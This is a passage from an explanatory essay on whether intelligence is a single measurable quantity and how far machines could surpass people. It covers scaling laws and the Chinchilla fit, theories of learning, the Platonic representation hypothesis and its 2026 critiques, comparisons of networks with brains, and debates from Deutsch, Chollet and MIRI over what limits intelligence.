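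The *g* factor also describes how people differ from one another rather than what makes any of them intelligent. In a population of identical people, it would disappear, even though they would be just as intelligent. So *g* can't show that intelligence has a single underlying principle, or that a scale based on human scores extends beyond the highest of them.

Language models show a similar pattern. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reported in 2024 that one factor accounted for roughly 80 percent of the differences among about a hundred models on standard benchmarks. In 2023, Burnell and his colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Genewein and colleagues recommend benchmark stitching, a method that places models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale so that researchers can follow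 progress over time.

Differences in training can explain much of the common factor in models' benchmark scores. Some models were trained with thousands of times more computation than others, and more training helps with almost everything. Testing children aged six to sixteen together would also produce a strong common factor, because the older ones would do better on every test. The benchmarks are also mostly written questions, so the factor doesn't measure ability at physical tasks such as folding laundry.

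### Must abilities line up on one scale?

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think that intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to list them or decide how much each counts. Humans succeed in a narrow range of environments, and most of their plans would fail immediately in the deep sea or interstellar space. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that an IQ test at best tracks other abilities in humans.

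The choice of weights can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose a machine scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in making sense of what it sees, while a person scores 50 and 90. With equal weights, the person is ahead by 70 to 67.5. If mathematics counts double, which is also a valid choice, the machine leads by about 77 to 63.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that an absurd error, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. They also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that different human skills are poorly correlated. This is less convincing, because scores on mental tests do correlate, though Gardner's list of intelligences includes music and control of one's body, which ordinary test batteries hardly measure.

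Their objection mainly undermines statements such as "twice as intelligent as a person" and graphs that show intelligence rising along a single line. It undermines the idea of superintelligence less, because a system that is better than another at every task comes out ahead under any choice of weights. Bennett bases his own definition on this kind of comparison. He counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some more. This definition doesn't need a single number, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked, including the machine and the person above.

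Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any machine will ever outperform people at virtually every intellectual task. They expect people to keep some strengths as long as machines are built differently from brains. This forecast doesn't follow from their view that intelligence has many dimensions. A difference in design explains why a machine would have unfamiliar weaknesses, but not why engineers could never raise its weakest abilities to the human level.

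## What laws have been found in machines that learn?

Experiments, unlike definitions alone, might show whether intelligence follows principles that people can discover. Neural networks are convenient subjects because a researcher can train hundreds of them and change one thing at a time. The best-known regularity from such experiments is that a network's error falls predictably as the network and its training data grow.

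### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and plotted their loss, which is the logarithmic score described earlier with its sign reversed, so lower is better. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives a probability of about one in seven to the word or piece of a word that actually comes next, since e^(−1.94) ≈ 0.14. Kaplan's group found that the loss followed a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in size, data or computation cut the loss by the same percentage. Some of the trends held as the quantity being scaled grew by a factor of more than ten million. The group advised anyone with ten times as much computation to make the network 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer.

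Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind gave different advice. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the results with the formula

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of word-pieces in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and endless text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite network and finite data. Hoffmann's group published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

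For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion word-pieces of text, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the loss is about 1.94. Making both the model and the text ten times larger divides the size term by 10^0.34, or 2.2, and the data term by 10^0.28, or 1.9, which lowers the loss to about 1.81. This takes about a hundred times as much computation, because training computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text.

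The formula also explains why Hoffmann's advice differed from Kaplan's. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion word-pieces of text, for which the formula predicts a loss of 1.99. Hoffmann's group used roughly the same computation to train Chinchilla, the model in the example above, which had a quarter as many parameters (70 billion) but much more text (1.4 trillion word-pieces). Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

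In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and three co-workers tried to repeat the fit, using data points read off a graph in Hoffmann's paper. The published constants fitted those points poorly, and the stated margins of error were far too narrow. Margins that small would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's group had probably done fewer than 500. Their corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

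| | Loss with the published constants | Loss with the corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion word-pieces | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion word-pieces | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited parameters and data | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The corrected constants still support increasing size and data together, but they lower the estimate of how much improvement is left. Chinchilla was 0.25 above the floor with the published constants and is 0.16 above it with the corrected ones. The largest model in the fit had 16 billion parameters, so the second row is already a long extrapolation and the third extrapolates to infinity. This makes the formula much more reliable for predicting the next model than for predicting the limit of improvement.

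Developers no longer follow Hoffmann's recipe exactly. In 2024 Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion word-pieces. Hoffmann's formula gives such a model a loss of about 1.95, nearly as good as Chinchilla's, though the comparison is rough because Meta used different text. Training it took about a fifth more computation than training Chinchilla. The extra training is worthwhile because the smaller model costs far less to run.

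Much recent training also rewards a model for solving problems rather than predicting text, and this produces different curves. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and his co-workers spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on this kind of training and found that performance followed an S-shaped curve, levelling off at a height that depended on the training method. Even for ordinary training, Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive only over a limited range and cite cases in which the simple formulas fail. With a fixed set of examples, a network's error on new cases can also rise as the network becomes just large enough to memorise the examples, then fall again as it grows further.

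### Why are the curves so regular?

Nobody knows for certain why error follows a power law. One explanation starts from the idea that natural data are simpler than they look, as does the textbook by Buchanan and colleagues. A black-and-white photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a list of a million numbers. But if every photograph in a collection shows the same lamp turned to a different angle, the angle alone determines all million numbers, so the collection has only one dimension.

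Suppose a network bases its prediction for each new case on the closest example in its training data. Ten times as many examples cut the distance to the closest one by a factor of about ten if the data have one dimension, but only by 10^(1/10), or about 1.26, if they have ten. Error then falls as a power of the number of examples, and more slowly the more dimensions the data have.

Another explanation is based on the skills a network learns. A few skills help with nearly every sentence and many others help only rarely, much as a few words make up most of any text. If a network learns skills roughly in order of usefulness, it may learn each one abruptly, but its average error still falls smoothly because there are so many skills.

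Both explanations can produce curves of the right shape, so the shape alone isn't evidence for one over the other. A harder test is to predict the exponents, such as 0.34 and 0.28, from measurements of the data before training a network. Jamie Simon and colleagues report that no theory can reliably do this in realistic settings, though they cite some recent progress. They add that the exponents may also depend on the network's layout and learning rule.

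### A mechanics of learning

Jamie Simon and colleagues nevertheless offer five lines of evidence for the "mechanics" of learning that they expect.

One is that mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. A network without the bending function σ still learns in an interesting way, because its layers multiply one another. The smallest example multiplies its input by two adjustable numbers in turn. If the correct overall multiplier is s and the two numbers start out small and equal, their product u changes at the rate

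du/dt = 2u(s − u)

When u is tiny it hardly grows, then it climbs quickly and levels off at s. A pattern twice as strong takes about half as long to learn. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and his co-workers showed that larger networks of this kind, given suitable starting values, learn the patterns in their data one after another, strongest first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

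Researchers have found more results by studying networks of infinite width, which are often easier to analyse than finite ones. This work revealed two ways of learning, called "lazy" and "rich". In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 200 neurons to imitate a network with three. When they scaled the larger network's output down to a tenth, learning was rich, and its neurons lined up with the three in the smaller network, which recovered the structure behind the data. When they scaled the output up thirtyfold, learning was lazy, and the error still fell but the neurons hardly changed.

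Some laws are simple and empirical, such as the scaling laws. Another law of this kind concerns η, the step size in the learning rule. In the one-number network described earlier, the error was (2θ − 6)², and its slope changes by 8 for every unit of θ, a figure researchers call the sharpness. The rule works only if η is below 2 divided by the sharpness, which here is 2/8, or 0.25. With η = 0.3 and θ starting at 1, θ jumps to 5.8 and then to −0.92, getting further from the right answer, 3, each time. In a large network the sharpness changes during training. Jeremy Cohen and his co-workers found in 2021 that, when every step uses all the data, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η, the threshold for instability, and then stays close to it.

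The fourth line of evidence is the most useful to engineers. The best step size usually shrinks as networks get wider, so a setting that suits a small network may ruin a large one. Greg Yang and his colleagues worked out how to rescale a network so that the best step size stays nearly the same at every width. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million parameters and applied the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7 percent as much computation as training the large model.

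Networks with different designs often behave alike. Image generators turn random noise into pictures, and two generators with quite different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise.

Of these results, Yang's is the strongest evidence for a useful theory, because it let engineers choose settings for a large model without experimenting on it. Saxe's equations are exact, but they describe networks nobody would use for practical work.

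Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that decades of effort have produced no theory. They reply that the large networks most worth explaining are recent, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are too primitive to explain a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full explanation will take a long time, but point out that partial theories such as Yang's are already useful. They also largely agree with people who think the real mystery is the structure of data, and want a theory of data as well. Another worry is that AI will work out the theory first. Simon and colleagues expect people and machines to do it together, and think people will need a theory they can follow to oversee the machines.

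Their ten open problems include finding a general, solvable model of a deep network that keeps the bending function, identifying exactly what kind of simplicity networks prefer, explaining why some learning rules work better than others, and mathematically defining the "features" that researchers say networks learn. They predict that a theory will solve these problems within a decade.

### Do different networks learn the same picture of the world?

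Another of the ten problems is to say in what sense differently trained networks learn similar things. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who know the world only from shadows on the wall. If true, the hypothesis supports the claim that intelligence has a structure of its own, which any good enough learner will find.

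Inside a network, every input becomes a long list of numbers. The lists in two networks can't be compared entry by entry, because the third number in one has nothing to do with the third number in the other. Researchers therefore compare which inputs each network represents as similar. Huh's team used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others with the most similar lists in a vision model, and then did the same for its caption in a language model. If two of the ten are the same in both models, the picture scores 0.2. The overall score is the average across all pictures, and unrelated networks would get about 0.01 by chance.

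Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher on similarity to vision models, even vision models trained without any text. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were also more similar to one another. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

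They give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks prefer simple solutions. They also have a mathematical argument, which applies to an idealised world. Certain networks learn by telling things that occur together from things that don't. With enough data, the similarity that such a network assigns to a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

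ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding both close together. Suppose cups and saucers each appear in 1 percent of scenes and appear together in 0.5 percent. The result is ln(0.005 / 0.0001) = ln 50, or about 3.9. The probabilities come from the world, so a network that learns from pictures and one that learns from descriptions should both arrive at 3.9. Something like this does happen with colours. Huh and colleagues worked out which colours are similar from how often they occur together in pictures, and the result roughly matched both what language models learn from text and what people perceive.

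The proof requires each picture to have exactly one description that loses no information. Huh and colleagues recognise that real descriptions don't meet this requirement, since no caption fully conveys a solar eclipse and a belief in free speech is hard to draw.

### The tests of 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike for reasons that have nothing to do with what they learned. On some measures, long lists of numbers appear similar even when they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 40-layer networks allow 1,600, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

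Gröger and colleagues measured how much of the similarity between networks was due to chance by shuffling the pairs, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions. They then corrected the real scores for chance, and most of the evidence that networks converge on the same overall arrangement disappeared. The same items were still neighbours across networks, but how close they were to each other differed.

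In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then questioned how far vision and language models agree about neighbours. Among 1,024 pictures there may be only a few cars, so both models pick them as neighbours of any other car. Among millions, the vision model may pick cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks captions about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collection. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words.

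Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models and found that their similarity to vision models no longer rose as predicted when they were ranked by tests of knowledge and reasoning. The trend partly continued when they were ranked by tests closer to plain text prediction. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Alexei Efros, one of Koepke's co-authors, had advised three of the four people who proposed the hypothesis. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), he says that people go to art museums instead of just reading the catalogue because much of what we see is hard to put into words. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, replies that scientists look for what things have in common.

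Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute some of these criticisms in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that a larger collection makes the neighbour test stricter, because the ten nearest items are much closer, and that this explains at least part of the fall in scores. They also find that Gröger's correction can erase a trend when applied to the best match over all layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend towards a similar overall arrangement survived, so they consider the question open.

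*From Plato to Aristotle* also weakens one argument for convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looked for global structure in the shortest set of links that joins all the items, and found that networks increasingly share those links. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the shared links connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so most of this agreement is local.

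The agreement on broad categories has survived every test so far. It may come from the world, as Huh and colleagues think, or from the people who supplied the data, since the same people take the photographs and write the captions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that similar internal structure isn't enough to show that two networks represent reality. For example, two networks that both learned to recognise cows by the grass behind them would match each other well and make the same mistakes.

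### Networks and brains

Comparing machines with brains is a better test, because brains aren't trained on web pages. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field had a program learn to describe small patches of natural scenes using as few active units as possible. Although nobody had told the program about edges, its units came to respond to edges at particular angles, as many cells do in the first visual area of the brain.

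In 2014 Daniel Yamins and his co-workers showed the same pictures to monkeys and neural networks. They used a weighted sum of a network's activity to predict how strongly each recorded brain cell would respond, and checked the predictions on new pictures. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the cells' responses better, although the researchers had not trained them to resemble a brain. The best network accounted for about half of the predictable variation in cell responses in an area that helps monkeys recognise objects.

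*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies Huh's hypothesis to language. If networks and brains share a representation, then models should match brain recordings better when they are larger, have more varied training, or learn from both text and images. The paper points to a stronger match for models that learn from more than one kind of data.

The weighted sums are a weakness in much of this research. With thousands of units to choose from, a researcher can often find weights that make an unsuitable network look brainlike, and Gröger and colleagues warn that this can inflate the scores. The simulated fly that walked with a worm's nervous system had a similar problem. The choice of similarity measure can also change which network seems most brainlike.

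People and networks behave differently in ways that these scores miss. Robert Geirhos and his co-workers showed both a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People saw a cat, while standard networks of the time usually went by the texture and said "elephant". Jamie Simon and colleagues say that how closely networks resemble brains is controversial.

The edge detectors are the most convincing case because they have a clear explanation. Edges describe natural scenes compactly, which can benefit both a brain and a program. Planning and conversation have no comparably clear explanation.

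### From error to ability

Scaling laws predict a model's average error, or loss, but its abilities don't follow from that in any simple way. Suppose a model gives the correct digit in a sum a probability of 0.1, and later learns to give it nearly 1. Its loss on that digit falls by about 2.3. But if such digits make up one in 10,000 word-pieces, the average loss falls by only 0.00023, which would be too small to see on a graph even though the model has learned arithmetic.

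Steady progress can also look sudden to someone who sees only final answers. If a problem takes ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will solve it 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it will solve the problem 35 percent of the time, and at 98 percent, 82 percent of the time. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can yet tell whether new abilities will grow in proportion to computation or whether each further gain will need exponentially more of it.

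A low loss isn't the same as intelligence either. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and three co-workers had people guess the next word-piece in a text, as language models do. People did worse than even fairly small models, though those models were much less capable than people in almost every other way.

The laws also don't resolve Landgrebe and Smith's objection about distribution shift, because researchers usually measure loss on new text of the same kind as the training text.

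### Laws of intelligence, or of one kind of machine?

A scaling law holds within one family of networks, and another family may have different constants. Even across families, nearly all networks learn by the same kind of small adjustments, run on similar chips and use data that people produced. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, which could make networks converge on humanlike representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also expect systems built for a single purpose to find their own shortcuts.

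Buchanan and colleagues similarly limit their claim. They describe their book as a first attempt at a mathematical theory of intelligence, but only at the level of acquiring knowledge from experience and storing it as memory. They treat more advanced forms as open problems.

Simon and colleagues compare the laws found so far to Kepler's, which described the orbits of the planets decades before anyone could explain them. Newton's explanation also covered moons, tides and falling apples, which showed how general the regularity was. A theory that derived the scaling exponents might similarly show whether they depend on neural networks, on the data or on learning itself.

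In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom reported that the time people need for a task falls as a power of the amount of practice, in skills as different as rolling cigars and reading upside-down text. This looks like a scaling law for people, but when Andrew Heathcote and his co-workers reanalysed data from individual learners in 2000, they found that most followed an exponential curve. Averaging many exponential curves can produce something very close to a power law, much as averaging over many abruptly learned skills might do in a network. People and networks could therefore share the curve without learning in the same way.

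## Is there much room above human intelligence?

Scaling laws describe how networks improve, but they don't show how far networks could surpass people. Engineers might reach the human level and find almost nothing left to gain. People who expect a lot of room above that level usually start their argument with the brain, which evolved under limits that don't apply to machines.

### The brain as hardware

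The fastest nerve fibres in the human body carry signals at about 100 metres a second. At that speed, a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020) gives the speed of signals in an electronic computer as around 100 million metres a second, so an electronic signal could travel 150 kilometres in the same time.

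Neurons also fire slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the average rate in the mammalian cortex, the brain's outer layer, at a few pulses a second. The clock in an ordinary computer chip ticks a few billion times a second.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and can't be much bigger, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains, and its owners can expand it by adding buildings.

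The brain has some advantages over machines. A Blackwell Ultra chip uses up to about 1,400 watts, and if Carlsmith's best guess about the brain's computation is right, the brain does nearly 30 times as much computation per unit of energy. A neuron also does more than a transistor because it combines signals from thousands of other cells. The ratio of a few pulses to a few billion ticks therefore greatly exaggerates the difference.

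### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister also estimated the speed of a whole person. They measured it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A very good typist copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. With five characters to a word, and about one bit to a character because English is so predictable, that makes

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second

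Other tasks give similar figures. A shuffled deck of 52 cards can be in about 2²²⁶ orders, and a record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. The champion at memorising strings of zeros and ones managed about 5 bits a second. Some activities are faster, such as reading, at 28 to 45 bits a second, so ten is only a rough average. But the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about ten, the same as the average for a whole person.

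*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. Hitting a key harder doesn't count, because the text stays the same. The rate therefore measures how fast people choose between outcomes, not how well. Choosing among 35 legal chess moves conveys at most about five bits, whether the player is a beginner or a grandmaster.

Zheng and Meister suggest that human thought is slow because of how brains evolved. The first nervous systems probably steered animals towards food, and an animal can only be in one place and move in one direction at a time. Human thought may have inherited this restriction, which would explain why even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, though examining them all at once would be a huge advantage. If this is right, the limit comes from the brain's history, and engineers have no reason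 to copy it.

More computing power doesn't help without a program that can use it, so its doubling every two years isn't enough to show that machines will excel at every human task.

Human working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about, is also small. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the psychologist George Miller's classic estimate of seven items, give or take two. This is why most people need paper to multiply 4,738 by 6,294. A language model can work with several books at once, though it may overlook something in them.

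People do have a large advantage in how little they need to learn from. Someone who absorbed ten bits a second, day and night for 100 years, would take in less than four gigabytes. By the same measure, the text that Meta used to train Llama 3 contains about 2,000 times as much. (Zheng and Meister consider the objection that people absorb far more unconsciously, but find no convincing evidence for it.)

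### What software can do and brains can't

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power. Machines can take in and put out information faster than humans, think faster, and have far larger memories. A program can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while it is running. Its owners can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, whereas every new surgeon needs years of training. Copies can also share what they learn. A thousand copies could each practise on different cases for a day, and a program could then average the changes to their adjustable numbers and give the result to all of them.

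Genewein and colleagues also mention the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication has helped people by forcing them to condense their experience into a few deep ideas. A machine that can exchange raw data may never need to do this. Training on human writing seems to give machines many of these ideas anyway, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

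### Faster, more numerous or better?

Most of these advantages concern speed and numbers, which differ from better thinking. Suppose a program has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If 500 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 percent

Running enough copies of a mediocre program can make it look brilliant, but only if the program has some chance of finding the right answer, the copies don't all make the same mistake, and someone can recognise the right answer among 500 attempts.

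Adding people often helps less than one might expect. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum and had advice from strong young players. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, takes this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently because speech conveys information so slowly. The game shows that one better player can beat thousands of weaker ones, but it was only one game, and the crowd combined its ideas crudely, by voting on moves.

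Genewein and colleagues agree that running more copies of a system doesn't make any one copy more intelligent. But they think that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to a superintelligence. This is reasonable if superintelligence means outperforming large groups of experts.

Better thinking may be harder to achieve. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, proposes that machines trained mainly on human writing face an "abstraction barrier" and can recombine human concepts but can't discover fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. If the barrier exists, machines might surpass people only through speed,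 memory and numbers.

No person of that time could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and measurements to get from Newton to Einstein. The comparison would be fairer if the model could also run experiments and build on its own results, with no time limit.

### Could a machine understand what people never could?

David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that machines can't surpass people in kind. Roughly, his argument is:

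1. All general-purpose computers can run the same programs, given enough time and memory.
2. The brain is such a computer, and people can extend its memory with paper and its speed with machines.
3. People can create explanations, and this ability has no built-in boundary. If something can be explained at all, people can come to understand it.
4. So a machine might think faster or remember more than people, but it could not understand anything that is forever beyond them.

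Deutsch therefore calls people "universal explainers". The third step is the boldest, because being able to run any program does not guarantee understanding what it does. Deutsch accepts it because people have already explained things far outside their ancestors' experience, such as why stars shine. That is impressive evidence, but it can't show that people can explain everything.

Deutsch's argument resembles Hassabis's claim that brains could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that people have finite memory, time and attention. Deutsch can accept that point, since his claim is about what people could do with more time and better tools.

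In practice, though, that leaves machines a lot of room. If a machine produced a correct explanation that took 300 years to read, people could understand it in principle, but no one would live long enough to finish it. Following an explanation is also much easier than finding one. Students now learn in a year the calculus that took mathematicians generations to develop.

MIRI gives the example of showing someone in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. That person wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. Deutsch could answer that a good teacher could explain it in a few lessons. But someone who already understands the principle can build the machine before anyone else has learned it.

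### Chollet on surroundings and culture

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* gave a different reason for doubting that machines can rapidly surpass humans. He argued that a brain is only one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company don't learn to speak. People with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power, so Chollet expected a superhuman brain in a human body to achieve little more than a clever person does today.

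In its reply to the essay, MIRI argues that children have always grown up among other people, so evolution didn't select for brains that could develop without them. Children's dependence on other people doesn't show that every intelligent system must be equally dependent. A machine would also need some experience, but it might need three days of it rather than thirty years.

MIRI argues that people are too alike for high IQs to show how much intelligence is possible, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's achievements don't show what a human can do. If a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024) would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the ability strongly. Complex brain machinery is therefore nearly the same in everyone, including geniuses.

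MIRI's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go and taught itself to play far better than any person in three days. This shows that a machine can surpass people at a skill without absorbing human culture. But it also supports part of Chollet's case, because the program needed an enormous amount of experience. It played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It could get that experience quickly because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. Nobody can simulate a marriage or a new drug's effects on the body anywhere near as well, so Chollet's argument is stronger in those areas.

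In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes and disputes a later post in which Chollet compares intelligence to the roundness of a ball. Making a lumpy ball rounder helps at first, but once it is close to a perfect sphere, more work hardly matters. The comparison fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency, since nothing can be more than perfectly efficient.

MIRI's reply, written earlier, contains an example that fits this idea well. An observer who has seen M heads and N tails can estimate the chance of heads on the next toss as

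(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

If the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, this rule's estimate gets close to 73 percent after a few hundred tosses, and even a superintelligence could do hardly any better. But if the sequence is heads, tails, tails, over and over, the rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person spots the pattern and can predict every toss after that. So a learner can be nearly perfect for one kind of problem and poor at another. Chollet may be right that intelligence has a limit, just as a ball can't get rounder than a sphere, but the comparison doesn't show how close people already are to that limit.

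### Three games

How much room there is above people depends on the task, as three simple games show.

In one game, players predict a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The best strategy is to say "heads" every time, which is right 60 percent of the time in the long run. In experiments, many people instead say "heads" on about 60 percent of the tosses, so they are right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time. A machine could beat them by eight percentage points, but it couldn't beat a person who always says "heads".

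That ceiling depends on what the players can observe. The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers build a device that tosses a coin so consistently that it always lands the same way up. A player who could measure each toss exactly might therefore predict nearly all of them.

Noughts and crosses leaves no room for skill above the human level. Perfect play by both sides always leads to a draw, and many children learn to play perfectly, so no opponent, however intelligent, can beat them.

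In chess the ceiling is far above people. The standard rating system gives a player who is rated d points higher than the opponent an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A gap of 200 points gives 76 percent and a gap of 800 gives 99 percent, which could mean 98 wins and two draws in 100 games. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, and lists for chess programs put the best ones above 3,600. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because the top programs rarely play people, but nobody doubts that the gap is very large. The best programs draw most of their games against one another, so they may be close to the ceiling themselves.

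*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against ranking all minds on a single scale. The three games also support this view, because the same machine could have no advantage over a person in one game and an overwhelming advantage in another.

### How many tasks are like chess?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect machines to far surpass people at few tasks, because they think human limits are seldom severe enough to allow it. They name two tasks that people often worry about, forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that machines won't do meaningfully better at either than trained people, especially teams with simple tools.

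Simple arithmetic shows why they could be right about forecasting. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, each of many events has a 70 percent chance of happening. A common score for forecasts is the squared error, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster, who always says 70 percent, will average 0.21 because chance makes some error unavoidable. Someone who always says 60 percent will average 0.22, which is almost as good.

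But a small difference in accuracy can be worth a lot of money. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and a ticket that pays $1 when it happens sells for 60 cents, a perfect forecaster who buys the ticket makes an average profit of 10 cents, about 17 percent of the price. More information could also raise the limit on accuracy, as it does for someone who can measure a coin toss. A machine that read every local newspaper overnight might know things about an election that no team of people had time to discover. The limit on persuasion is less definite because it depends on the listeners, who have more reason to resist the more they stand to lose by giving in.

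Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is therefore a prediction, and researchers have begun to test it with experiments. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about both tasks, and few others resemble chess, those few could matter enormously. Genewein and colleagues count AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman at its one task. If machines can also far surpass people at finding new drugs or breaking into computers, they could change the world even if they forecast elections no better than a good pollster.

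### Limits on any intelligence

Some limits apply to every possible mind, and Genewein and colleagues include the speed of light among them. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least 0.067 seconds to get halfway round the Earth. A chip running at three billion cycles a second completes about 200 million cycles in that time. A mind spread across the planet could be very large, but its distant parts could not coordinate as quickly as the parts of a single chip.

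Computation also takes energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. *Brain activity and cognition* says that modern computers are still far from this limit. A Blackwell Ultra chip uses about 200 million times this minimum for each arithmetic operation. Even if one operation erases thousands of bits, engineers could in principle make chips tens of thousands of times more efficient.

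Unpredictability is a closer limit for some tasks. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would then extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times more precise than today's. Intelligence can help design better instruments and models, but it can't change how fast measurement errors grow.

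Experiments take time too. Nobody can observe a drug's effects after five years without waiting five years, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace the trial. Suppose that 2 percent of a research project consists of waiting for experiments and the rest is thinking. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.02 + 0.98/1000) ≈ 48

If waiting for experiments takes up half of a research project, even infinitely fast thinking can only double the project's speed. But a cleverer researcher might need fewer experiments, which would shorten the wait.

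These limits are generally far above the human level. MIRI calls it a fallacy to treat something as harmless because it has a limit, and gives the example of a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but would still burn through any protective suit. The limits matter most where people are already close to them, as in noughts and crosses and perhaps in forecasting elections.

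## Have machines surpassed people, and how could they?

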